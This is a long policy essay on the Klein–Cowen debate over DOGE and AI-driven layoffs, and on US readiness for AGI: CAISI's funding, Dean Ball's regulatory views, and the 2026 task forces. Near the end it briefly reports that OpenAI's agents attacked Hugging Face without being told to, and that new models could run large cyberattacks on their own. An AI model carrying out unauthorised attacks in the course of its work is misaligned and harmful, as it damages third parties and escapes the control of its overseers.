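Klein then pointed out that AGI wasn't really doing anything in Cowen's example. The agency improved because it had a coherent idea of what aid was for and leaders who were willing to upset the bureaucracy to act on it. A government could have had both in 2025. Klein thought the dispute was really about whether the United States should give aid at all, since the Trump administration had expressed no desire to save lives in other countries. He said people often talk about efficiency to hide their values.

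Klein discussed USAID again on 25 March with Santi Ruiz, who runs Statecraft, in The Ezra Klein Show's *What Is DOGE’s Real Goal?* (2025). Ruiz is to Klein's right and initially had higher hopes for DOGE. He said USAID's chief economist, who had worked hard to get more of the agency's money to where it was supposed to go, had lost the job. Anyone trying to build Cowen's leaner agency would have wanted to keep that person. Ruiz also said the State Department wanted to protect PEPFAR, the American programme against AIDS abroad, but DOGE staff were apparently cancelling its grants as they were due to go out.

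Cowen was describing a future agency, and he told Klein he wasn't defending what had happened to the existing one. His example is attractive as a goal but gives little support for early layoffs, because USAID had reached roughly the staffing he wanted while losing the programmes its staff were there to run.

### What it costs to fire people too soon

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office pays its staff $50 million a year for work worth $75 million to the public, and that AI will one day do the same work for almost nothing. Dismissing the staff now would cost the public a net $25 million a year until the AI is ready. If the government waits instead, and the office needs two years to reorganise once the AI works, it will pay $100 million in unnecessary wages. Early dismissal is therefore better if the AI arrives in less than four years.

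If the work is worth $150 million, dismissing staff early costs $100 million a year and makes sense only if the AI arrives within one year. If the work is worth less than the wages, the office should let people go whether or not AI is coming. Klein told Cowen that only someone with a very low opinion of the federal government and its staff could believe that DOGE wouldn't break things people needed. In this example, that opinion matters as much as any forecast of when AI will arrive. If Marcus is right to doubt the forecast dates, the posts could stand empty for many years.

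The example leaves out how hard it is to rehire people, which is a serious problem for Cowen's plan. He and Klein both think the government makes it too hard to dismiss people, but it is also slow to hire them, as Jack Cable found at the Pentagon. If the government fires people quickly but still hires slowly, it can't easily undo its mistakes, and experienced people may have found other work by the time it asks them back. Klein said officials had dismissed staff without realising they worked on nuclear safety, then tried desperately to reach them.

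Musk's rule for cutting, which Klein quoted to Ruiz from Walter Isaacson's biography, is that if you don't end up adding back at least 10 per cent of what you delete, you haven't deleted enough. The rule suits a rocket company, where engineers soon find out that they removed something important because the rocket blows up. When a government stops investigating scams, victims lose their money, but the mistake is less obvious. People in poor countries who lose aid can't call a member of Congress to get it back. Ruiz said this was the part of DOGE's approach he found hardest to defend, though he thought its supporters would answer that if Americans didn't complain about losing a programme, they shouldn't have been paying for it.

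He gave the example of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which studies avoidable hospital deaths, among other things. On a list of costs, it looks like half a billion dollars a year of miscellaneous research. But the research also helps hospitals stop giving treatments that don't work, so closing the agency could cost more than it saves, and no one could tell for years.

Layoffs also don't remove kludges, most of which are in rules, contracts and old software. In an office of 100 people, required procedures might take up the work of 40, leaving 60 to serve the public. If the government dismisses 30 people but keeps the procedures, the number serving the public falls by half, to 30. Cowen could reply that a failure that bad would force the next administration to scrap the procedures. It might, but even the pandemic led to very little reform of state unemployment offices.

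Klein's position has weaknesses too. He expected AGI within two or three years, while Cowen thought rebuilding the government would take 8 to 12 years. If both were right, a government that waited for proof that AI could do the work would begin years too late. Deciding on aims first can also become a process that nobody finishes, which is the failure Klein criticises in Democrats. Cowen's timetable is also a problem for his own position. Counting from 2025, the rebuilding would end between 2033 and 2037, so if AGI came by 2028, agencies would have to deal with it when they were least able to cope.

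### Klein's synthesis and "dark abundance"

Klein hoped that DOGE would eventually lead to something good, through a process of "thesis, antithesis, and synthesis". The thesis was the Democratic way of running government, in which officials treated whatever lawyers told them as binding, even when it rested on a strained reading of the law. Trump and Musk were the antithesis. Klein thought some of their firings and withholding of money were clearly illegal, but he also thought they had proved that many supposedly fixed limits were only norms. For example, he had often heard that social insurance programmes worked poorly because their designers couldn't get Treasury data, but it turned out that people determined to get the data could do so.

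In the synthesis, a later administration would use this freedom to make government work. Klein said people who believe in government should feel "some anger and shame" that they gave up on reforming it and left the job to Musk. This concedes a good deal to Cowen, since Klein's best outcome depends on lessons from the disruption he opposed. But DOGE also destroyed things that a synthesis would need. Klein mentioned the US Digital Service and 18F, two teams that had improved how the government buys and builds software.

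An administration can also get around bad rules without firing people first. Ruiz said that Biden's officials used exemptions from the normal hiring system to staff the office that ran the CHIPS programme, which subsidised American semiconductor factories. This let them recruit much as a private company does, and they quickly hired very good people, many from Wall Street. Klein thought it was telling that they did this for a programme they cared about and left the rest of the government as it was. Ruiz warned that public sector unions, which are part of the Democrats' coalition, would oppose using the exemptions more widely.

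Klein told Cowen that Teles called what DOGE was doing "dark abundance". Teles (2025), in *Varieties of Abundance*, later used the phrase for a school of thought close to the technology wing of Trump's coalition. Its supporters want a state that can rearm quickly, produce far more energy and keep the United States ahead in AI. They fear that China is pulling away and don't believe anyone can retrain the existing government in time, so they would replace much of it. Teles wrote that they take inspiration from "the spirit, if not the reality, of DOGE" and find the Trump administration somewhat clownish.

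Teles puts Cowen's state capacity libertarianism in a different group, which he calls Abundance Dynamism. Its members can imagine a much smaller civil service with higher pay and status. That matters for the USAID example, because an agency would probably run much better with 350 well-paid people it chose for the job than with 350 who happened to survive a purge. According to Teles, every variety of abundance wants officials to have more room to use expert judgement. Klein and Cowen both want that but disagree about how much of the existing government has to go first.

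### Whether DOGE was preparing for AGI

When Klein asked Cowen if he believed that DOGE was preparation for AGI, Cowen guessed that "maybe a fifth of them think that". Klein had been hearing the argument in Washington from people in and around the administration, including some he didn't associate with the tech right. They told him the government was too cumbersome to use AI well, so someone had to strip it down and rebuild it. They allowed that the people doing this might not know what it was for, so some of their argument was about what DOGE would make possible, whatever its intentions. On The Ezra Klein Show, Buchanan replied that he couldn't see how starting with USAID would prepare the government to make better AI policy.

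The most direct testimony comes from the political scientist Henry Farrell. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, he recalls speaking to someone close to DOGE, though not formally part of it, before its work had properly started. Farrell said that tearing out the government's ability to make decisions would be bad for America's ability to act in the world. The person replied, in Farrell's slight paraphrase, "so what? We'll have AGI by late 2026."

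The remark came from one unnamed person, and Farrell is a critic of DOGE. But it shows how damage to government can seem minor to people with short timelines, who expect AI to make the lost staff unnecessary soon. It is now late 2026, and GPT-6 Astra can't yet stand in for a government department. It still fails most of a test of automating office workflows.

Farrell overstates the connection when he writes that upheavals like DOGE "follow naturally" from the belief that AGI is near. He argues that if machines will soon be smarter than Nobel Prize winners, it is hard to see why anyone would keep expensive agencies to fund human scientists. But Klein and Buchanan also expected AGI or something close to it within a few years, and they concluded that the government needed more expertise. To support DOGE's cuts on these grounds, a person also has to believe that the machines will be ready to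 take over as soon as they arrive, and that little will go wrong before then.

Klein and Ruiz talked about DOGE's motives for more than an hour without offering AGI as one of them. Ruiz said that people in and around DOGE constantly brought up the national debt. He also described frustration at how little control Trump had over the executive branch in his first term, and a wish to destroy what the right sees as liberal centres of power. Klein doubted the debt explanation because the administration was also planning tax cuts of more than $4 trillion. He concluded that the goal of increasing Trump's personal control best predicted what DOGE did.

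Under Klein's test, preparing for AGI is a poor explanation for DOGE's cuts. A team with that aim would have protected the government's software experts, its data, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Ruiz said the bureau was already badly understaffed when DOGE cut about 15 of its 500 people, including some he believed were among the best. Trump's officials wanted the chip limits enforced, so Ruiz expected them to regret the cuts.

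Feeney (2025), writing in UnHerd, found the AI explanation more convincing because it made sense of moves that had confused him, such as firing park rangers and weather researchers. But almost any dismissal would fit the theory that DOGE was making room for machines, so these firings are weak evidence for it. The expectation of AGI probably encouraged some of the people involved and gave others a justification afterwards. Farrell himself says it was only one justification among several, and that he would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, had been reading manifestos about machine rule.

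### What DOGE did with AI

By April 2025, DOGE had tried to install AI systems that would supposedly find wasteful spending and help reduce the workforce, according to *DOGE and the United States of AI* (Hendrix, 2025). Farrell, drawing on a Wired article, wrote that one of DOGE's main ambitions seems to have been to put as much government information as possible into one large model that could answer questions about all of it. Feeney noted that some critics suspected the data was going to an AI that Musk was building, which the administration denied.

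DOGE used language models and AI agents for a variety of open-ended tasks. In "AI as Social Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reviewed the reporting and concluded that the results were often very bad. In one case, Wired reported, DOGE put a college student in charge of using AI to rewrite regulations. These failures support Klein's advice to test the AI before dismissing anyone. They are weaker evidence about what a careful agency could do, because DOGE was working in a great hurry with models that are now well over a year old. Ruiz had already complained in March 2025 that DOGE's small team confused millions with billions and wasn't learning quickly from its mistakes.

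### What officials do besides follow orders

Farrell and Shalizi also have a more general objection that would apply even to a competent DOGE. They say people who expect AGI to replace bureaucracy usually picture bureaucracy as a chain of command in which each layer distorts the leader's orders a little. Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in March 2025 that managers would soon be able to say "jump" and have up to millions of AI agents ask how high. If bureaucracies did nothing but carry out orders, replacing them with obedient machines would be an obvious improvement.

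But officials also have to choose between aims that nobody can measure on the same scale. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the political scientist Herbert Simon and his colleagues. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration was supposed to both stimulate the economy and give the unemployed immediate help. A project that did more of one might do less of the other, and officials could not calculate how much of one was worth giving up. A computer can find the best way to reach a goal once someone has set it, but balancing two goals is a political decision. Officials at every level make such decisions, often while they are still working out what the policy requires.

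Unusual cases are another difficulty. Developers train AI models to do well on average, which usually means accepting worse results in rare situations. A good benefits officer can learn something about the policy from a case the rules don't cover. An automated system may put the same case in the nearest category, with misplaced confidence. If only the dismissed officers would have noticed the problem, the agency may not find out about it.

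Farrell and Shalizi think AI in government could be extraordinarily good at translating between the military services, whose different jargons cause serious failures of coordination, and at combining information now held in separate field offices. They accept that AI might automate some processes completely. Their "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy full of AI will be harder to control than its supporters hope or its critics fear.

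Cowen's best reply is to compare the AI with the officials governments actually have. The personnel officer who rejected Jack Cable made the kind of mistake that Farrell and Shalizi expect from machines. Cowen also proposed keeping people at the top of each office, who could still choose between competing aims. This reply works well for routine tasks such as sorting documents, but less well where those choices come up further down, because a few people at the top can't weigh thousands of awkward cases, and the AI will handle those they don't have time for.

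### Whom the officials answer to

Many people who want a more capable government agreed with some of what DOGE said it was doing, and Farrell thinks this caused a lot of confusion. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he distinguishes their view from DOGE's by whom officials should respond to. In the thinking behind DOGE, officials should respond mainly, perhaps only, to the people at the top, and AI is useful because it gets around both ordinary inertia and deliberate resistance. Farrell adds that the same tools would suit the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, who also want subordinates who carry out their programme perfectly.

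The other group wants to free officials to do what is obviously right. Its members would remove layers of instructions, let staff work more easily with colleagues in other offices and give them better ways to hear from the public. Pahlka and Klein belong to this group. Klein told Cowen he wanted the people we call bureaucrats to have "much more agency". Cowen is harder to place because his picture of a few people giving orders to AI systems resembles the first model, but a smaller civil service with more status and authority could fit the second.

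The distinction explains why Klein could agree with many of Cowen's complaints and still reject the layoffs. Removing people helps if the problem is disobedience, even before the AI is ready, but makes things worse if the problem is that capable people can't use their judgement. Farrell accepts that some reforms would serve both aims. Making it easier to fire people, for example, would help both a manager who wants a better team and a president who wants a more obedient one.

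Farrell admits that the second group's vision of AI is "murkier" than DOGE's, which is a fair criticism of Klein, who told Cowen to decide what the AI was for but had few suggestions outside science and energy. Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) is more specific. AI could translate government services for people who don't speak English, help immigration judges with the clerical work in a backlog of millions of cases, and do a first review of documents in disability benefit claims. About 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on those claims, and the article warns that DOGE's cuts may double that number.

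## What preparation would consist of, and what governments have done

In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee, who once worked for Klein, responded to the Buchanan interview by asking what officials would do if they took AGI seriously. A member of Congress who believed everything Buchanan said still wouldn't have known which bill to support.

At least one group had made a specific request two months before the interview. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (Robusto, 2025) urged Congress to add $47.7 million for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses much of the government's AI expertise. Robusto wrote the memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation, with support from Inclusive Abundance, a group that promotes the abundance agenda. Klein could not get Buchanan to name both an agency and a sum, as the memo did. Still, $47.7 million seems small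 for what may be the most transformative technology in history.

People have since answered Lee more fully. Some want the government to build its own expertise now, some would delay most rules until the problem is clearer, and others care most about workers and patients. A government could do some of each, but the answers depend on different assumptions about how much time is left.

### Building capacity before a crisis

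Forethought recommends helping the government adopt AI faster and more safely by hiring technical staff, simplifying purchasing, and modernising agencies' software and data. Its essay on the AI adoption gap suggests letting agencies reuse each other's product approvals. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, reportedly wanted to use Cursor, a popular AI code editor. It had to choose another product because Cursor's maker didn't plan to go through the long and costly federal security process.

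Forethought wants more spending on cybersecurity and on testing AI before agencies use it where mistakes are serious. But it warns that if safeguards are too burdensome, agencies will drop them in a crisis, when they need them most. Pahlka made a similar complaint about the 300 security measures.

An agency that adopts AI slowly now may have to rush later, after a public failure or a change in the president's priorities. Its staff would then have little time for testing and little experience with AI. Forethought therefore suggests preparing "emergency teams" of AI experts whom the government could borrow at short notice. DOGE's hurried use of AI gives some idea of what can happen without such a team.

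The essay also plans for a "state capacity collapse", in which the federal government becomes largely ineffective. Other bodies would then have to take over some of its functions, and people worried about AI safety would work directly with AI companies on voluntary measures. Forethought considers both this collapse and a late rush "worryingly probable" and thinks neither will get much attention in advance.

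Planning for collapse carries two risks. Private substitutes might depend on the same companies that the government was supposed to supervise, and officials would have less reason to rebuild a function once someone else was performing it. Hammond's story of people retreating into private services describes how this could happen. But some backstops would be useful even if the government stayed healthy. For example, an independent group that can test AI models would give officials a second opinion, and could replace the government's own testing if that stopped.

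Building capacity makes sense if an agency needs longer to prepare than the warning it will get. Suppose a testing team takes three years to hire and train. The agency had to start in 2025 if AGI arrives in 2028, but could wait until 2037 if it arrives in 2040, and nobody will know the date in time to choose. The plan fails if AGI arrives before the team is ready, and borrowing experts would then be better. If AGI arrives late, the government will have paid some salaries early, but the team will probably have done useful work on weaker systems.

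### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, told Wiblin in September 2025 that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent. He still opposed most early regulation. He said people get very angry when government reacts to events instead of anticipating them, but that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive" because it responds to what the public wants.

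Ball's stronger argument is that early rules are hard to undo. He gave the example of open-source models, which might keep OpenAI from dominating everyone else if it were one day worth $50 trillion. A rule meant to prevent misuse could remove that protection. Ball admitted that open models might turn out to be terrible, and he doesn't think anyone knows enough yet to choose.

Many proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Ball expects those thresholds to become outdated and would rather regulate companies according to how much they spend on research and development. That spending is tax-deductible, so companies track it carefully and have a reason to overstate it rather than hide it. He would supervise the companies somewhat like banks, with inspectors reviewing how they manage risk and raising problems for them to fix, rather than approve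 each product as the FDA does, because the products change constantly.

Ball supports early action where the threat is well defined or where a measure would help in almost any future. His examples include transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, and encryption that future quantum computers can't break. He also worked on rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a virus. If suppliers screen every order longer than 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, a buyer can order pieces of 49 from several suppliers and join them together. Ball would add other defences, such as intelligence work, monitoring for new diseases, and rapid vaccine production. If three independent defences each stop 80 per cent of attempts, fewer than 1 in 100 gets past all of them. Real defences aren't fully independent, since someone clever enough to split an order may also know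 how to avoid the intelligence services.

His own record is fair evidence that waiting can work. A prominent sceptic of regulation, he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, in 2024. In 2025, after learning more about the technology and being impressed by reasoning models, he supported the bill's successor, SB 53, which became law.

Preparation is difficult because passing laws takes so long. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and California's legislators didn't pass SB 53 until September 2025. The article criticises Amodei for wanting transparency first and stricter rules later while thinking powerful AI is one or two years away. If a fairly light transparency law takes almost three years, binding rules will probably take longer.

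Ball's approach is right if the government can respond in the time between the first clear warning and the worst harm. He has some reason to expect enough time, because he thinks AI will take decades to spread through physical industries as companies replace old equipment. That reason is much weaker for someone who expects AI to start improving itself in 2027.

By May 2026 Ball sounded less patient. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*, a New York Times article written with a co-author from the other party, Ball (2026) warned that AI posed immediate risks to national security and that "Washington lacks urgency". They expected that, without a change of course, AI would overwhelm a "distracted and sclerotic" government. The article is consistent with what Ball told Wiblin, since cybersecurity was already one of his exceptions, but it suggests that the exceptions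 were becoming a large part of the problem.

Ball has since joined OpenAI. In August 2026 he launched a blog for its new Strategic Futures team, which asks how to restructure free society so that it preserves individual rights (Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*). He held his views on regulation long before he took the job, but readers of his current work have reason to bear in mind that OpenAI pays him.

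### Preparing people as well as agencies

Better testing of AI models would do little for a marketing graduate who can't find work. Clark's proposal to extend unemployment support would help her more directly, and Korinek's plan to tax consumption and capital would help fund that support. Income support should be the priority if job losses come faster than people can move into other work.

Preparing for job losses from AI also requires a government that can deliver benefits. Congress can raise a benefit quickly once it sees that people need it, but replacing the computer systems that pay it takes much longer. When Pahlka worked at California's unemployment department, it had already spent 11 years trying to buy a replacement system. So governments need to work on these systems well before anyone knows how many jobs AI will eliminate, but they can decide the size of the payments later.

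Drug approval reform also needs an early start, though the case for it depends little on AGI. Patients would gain whether the promising molecules came from AGI, narrower AI systems or human chemists. If officials took four years to write new rules for trials and the first trials under them took five, a reform begun in 2026 would produce its first results in 2035. If AGI is two years away, that would be too late to prepare the health system for its arrival.

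Klein made a broader proposal in a New York Times column on 31 May 2026. According to a summary by Claude in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026), he argued that people discuss preventing harm from AI far more than using it for the public's benefit, and that securing those benefits requires deliberate investment in data, financing and computing power. His proposal is closer to the argument of *Abundance* than anything he and Buchanan discussed, and it begins to supply the public agenda that he told Clark was missing.

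In a later Times column, Klein raised a problem that income support can't solve. A Bulgarian site republished it in translation as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога* ("AI could make us richer than ever"). Klein asked readers to imagine a red button that would make China the dominant power forever and make Americans richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work. In exchange, Americans would give up control and could never get it back. He thinks the future that AI investors hope for resembles this bargain, with AI in China's place.

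Klein generally doubts that work will disappear, because people are good at finding things to do. He finds the gradual loss of control he described in December 2025 much easier to imagine. Someone who shares his view could still want generous unemployment benefits, but these would only replace lost wages. Ball expressed a related worry to Wiblin, saying that if AI did all cognitive work better than people, they might be left with jobs such as home healthcare, religious work and sex work. He found it "very troubling" that nobody had described an attractive and stable society after superintelligence.

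### A testing centre with $15 million

Much of the US government's expertise on advanced AI is in a small centre inside NIST. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it more towards national security and foreign competitors. By November 2026 it had another name, given on its official NIST page as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name reflects President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

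The centre signs voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of what their systems could do in cyberattacks or in making biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with foreign ones. NIST reports that the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026. Its job also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which could conflict with its testing role if its own results ever supported the case for such regulation.

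The Institute for Progress, which publishes Statecraft, calls the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the government's main way of preparing for advanced AI. It states the abundance argument directly: "Readiness requires state capacity". It calculated the cost of the tasks in Ball's Action Plan and found that CAISI had far less money than it needed. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the funding figures that Congress was discussing in July.

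| Annual amount | What it represents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | What CAISI received in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years | FedScoop |
| $15 million | Its operating budget, including a loan from a federal technology fund | IFP |
| $20 million | Funding in a House bill to establish it in law | FedScoop |
| $26 million | A minimal version that could run basic tests | IFP |
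| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 | IFP |
| $84 million | Enough to carry out all its tasks on AI readiness | IFP |
| About $100 million | What the House bill's sponsor thinks it needs | FedScoop |
| $850 million | The same share of government spending as Britain devotes to its institute | IFP |

IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other expenses. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing power. The full $84 million is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. If AGI came ten years later than Klein's callers expected, ten years of that budget would have cost about as much as ten jets.

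Britain's AI Security Institute shows what a government can do when it treats this work as a priority. IFP used the institute's staffing as a benchmark. The United States would have to spend about 57 times CAISI's operating budget to match the British effort as a share of public spending. More money doesn't guarantee good tests, and a small share of the very large US budget can still fund a lot of work. Britain also has great trouble building railways, so a state can apparently be slow at construction and still create a serious technical institution.

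Money would only partly solve the American problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House hearing that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in private companies. He wanted the centre to bring in talented people for "tours of duty". America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scale at around $250,000, a fraction of what the industry pays even median AI talent. It also criticises slow hiring and notes that no statute establishes CAISI. Without one, the centre is easier for an administration to rename, redirect or close.

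The House science committee had unanimously advanced the bill to fix that. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the funding from $20 million to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could know exactly how much the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported it. The funding stayed at $20 million, which both of them thought was too low.

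*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, where Pahlka is a senior fellow, instead proposes a new laboratory sponsored by the Commerce Department. It argues that no existing federal institution has enough flexibility, scale and technical depth. CAISI would provide some of the expertise. The proposal resembles Hammond's advice to build new systems beside broken ones, although CAISI is arguably more under-resourced than broken.

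The centre's work also helps only if people can use it. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to have the centre resume publishing its evaluations of the most advanced models, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Officials may have good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help hackers. But members of Congress who can't see any results have to rely on the companies' accounts, as Buchanan's colleagues did.

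### The weeks after Mythos

The government faced an early test in spring 2026 from Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. IFP says people had warned for more than a year that AI was approaching this level, yet the government was "largely unprepared". In the days after the release, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting.

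The White House could assemble important people within days, but weeks later it still couldn't get Mythos to the officials who most needed to study it, those at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency's job is to defend the power systems and other critical infrastructure that Buchanan had worried about a year earlier.

Government can also act quickly and create new problems. By June, Ball was complaining about federal limits on who could use the most advanced models (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argued that every week of delay is expensive because an AI company recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve 100 approved companies. His point about costs is sound, but it doesn't show that the limits were wrong. If a few weeks of restricted access let banks and utilities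 repair their software first, the delay may have been worth a lot of lost revenue.

### A voluntary accord and a new czar

Pressure for a federal response grew after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 29 September, Trump met AI executives at the White House, and leaders of several companies signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of their work, KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported. The accord is voluntary. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), described it as a commitment to self-police and quoted Trump calling it "morally binding". Congress still hadn't passed a broad law regulating AI.

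External reviews could be useful if the reviewers see enough and can publish bad news. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can learn something important from voluntary access. But a company that signed a voluntary accord can stop cooperating when a review becomes inconvenient, and the companies least willing to cooperate probably need reviewing most.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton has no background in the technology industry, but he has experience supervising companies as a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He also helped establish his law firm's cybersecurity practice, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he has pointed to the ways the SEC and the Federal Reserve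 manage risk as models for AI. This resembles Ball's idea of supervising AI companies like banks, except that bank supervisors have legal powers.

The force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, so its recommendations should arrive around February 2027. It is supposed to consider civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that the force commissioned the president's science advisers at its first meeting to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. Clayton said the force also set out at the meeting how to make sure companies carry out the accord.

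The most promising item in the reported charter is a study of whether AI labs should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a duty would address Buchanan's complaint that officials know only what companies choose to tell them. The European Union already requires reports of serious incidents, so American officials could learn from its experience. About seven months after the Hugging Face attack, they will still be deciding whether to recommend the duty.

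The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. It will organise criminal and civil cases involving AI, prevent conflicts between different offices' investigations, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its stated concern is misuse by foreign states, criminal groups, and people or companies that break the law. The attack on Hugging Face does not fit that description well, because no one told the agents to carry it out.

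Democrats have criticised the president's force for lacking a foundation in law. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it had no durable strategy backed by Congress. In June, she and Obernolte had released a draft AI law containing part of an alternative, three years of authorised funding for CAISI, Tech Jack Solutions reported. That draft was also controversial because it would override some state laws.

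### Lack of knowledge, capacity or will

Governments can be unready because officials didn't know what was coming, couldn't act on what they knew, or didn't want to. In March 2025, Klein mostly described a lack of knowledge. Officials still lack knowledge about AI's effect on jobs, where economists disagree about what it has done so far, and about AI research inside the companies. But ignorance is a weak excuse on cybersecurity, where officials had more than a year of warnings before Mythos.

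A government can also lack knowledge because it lacks capacity. IFP gives the example of AI systems already running on the government's classified networks, which may have flaws that an enemy could exploit. Someone with the right access and skill could investigate, but no office has had the resources. Officials then get infrequent briefings that tell them little. CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, lists situational awareness as one of three capacities that government needs, along with agile policymaking and the ability to respond to incidents.

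Ball told Wiblin about some smaller, easily overlooked obstacles. Agencies that had cut staff under Trump had unspent salary money, but they couldn't move it to their technology budgets to pay for AI. Cowen's early layoffs could therefore free money that an agency couldn't spend on the AI meant to replace its staff. Freedom-of-information laws may also make officials' questions to chatbots public records. Ball said young staff therefore use AI on their personal accounts, which hides both the benefits and the security risks from their managers.

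Government use of AI in policy work has progressed somewhat since Buchanan's time, when nobody had asked Claude for a brief on jobs. While drafting the Action Plan, Ball asked AI models to list every legal power he had on a given issue and found them very good at it, but he didn't let them choose the policies.

Lack of will explains more of what happened in 2026. The country can afford the $84 million that IFP recommends, which is less than the Defense Department spends in an hour. Trump has resisted tighter rules because he thinks a slowdown could help China. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that being first "will better enable us to address those risks". Klein had heard the same reasoning from policymakers in 2025. The force may still recommend useful safeguards, but its chairman started from an assumption that Klein thinks leads officials to discard them.

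The companies and the government have also been waiting for each other. Pethokoukis's newsletter, Faster, Please!, reports that more than a thousand people in the industry signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, backed the idea of slowing down but told technology leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Any company can slow down alone, as Sacks says, but it will lose ground if its competitors don't. The newsletter also included a forecast that the government wouldn't lead a slowdown, partly because of political polarisation and partly because the Trump administration couldn't manage such a large effort. Hiring more experts would fix the lack of capacity but not the lack of political will.

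Klein's comments on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's move against Anthropic suggest that the government can be forceful with a leading AI company when it wants to be, though in this case it was acting over a contract dispute, not preparing for AGI. Klein wrote that barring the Pentagon's contractors from doing business with Anthropic would destroy the company, because even Amazon and Nvidia would have to stop working with it. Anthropic said the letter it received was narrower. Klein doubted that Hegseth had the legal authority for the wider ban, and asked how great a risk Claude could be if the military was still using it in the Iran war.

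Other supporters of abundance have focused more on particular remedies. IFP wants money for testing, and by mid-September Yglesias had a plan for dealing with rogue AI. Klein has repeatedly asked what kind of technology AI is. He interviewed Arvind Narayanan for The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) five days after Clayton's appointment. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, many of the necessary tools already exist, and the government mainly needs the staff and determination to use them.

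Political will may change before the task force reports. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, warned in November that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams. Democrats had just won new majorities in the midterm elections, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that they would investigate what AI companies had been doing. Hearings could reveal information the companies haven't volunteered. A new AI law would still need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
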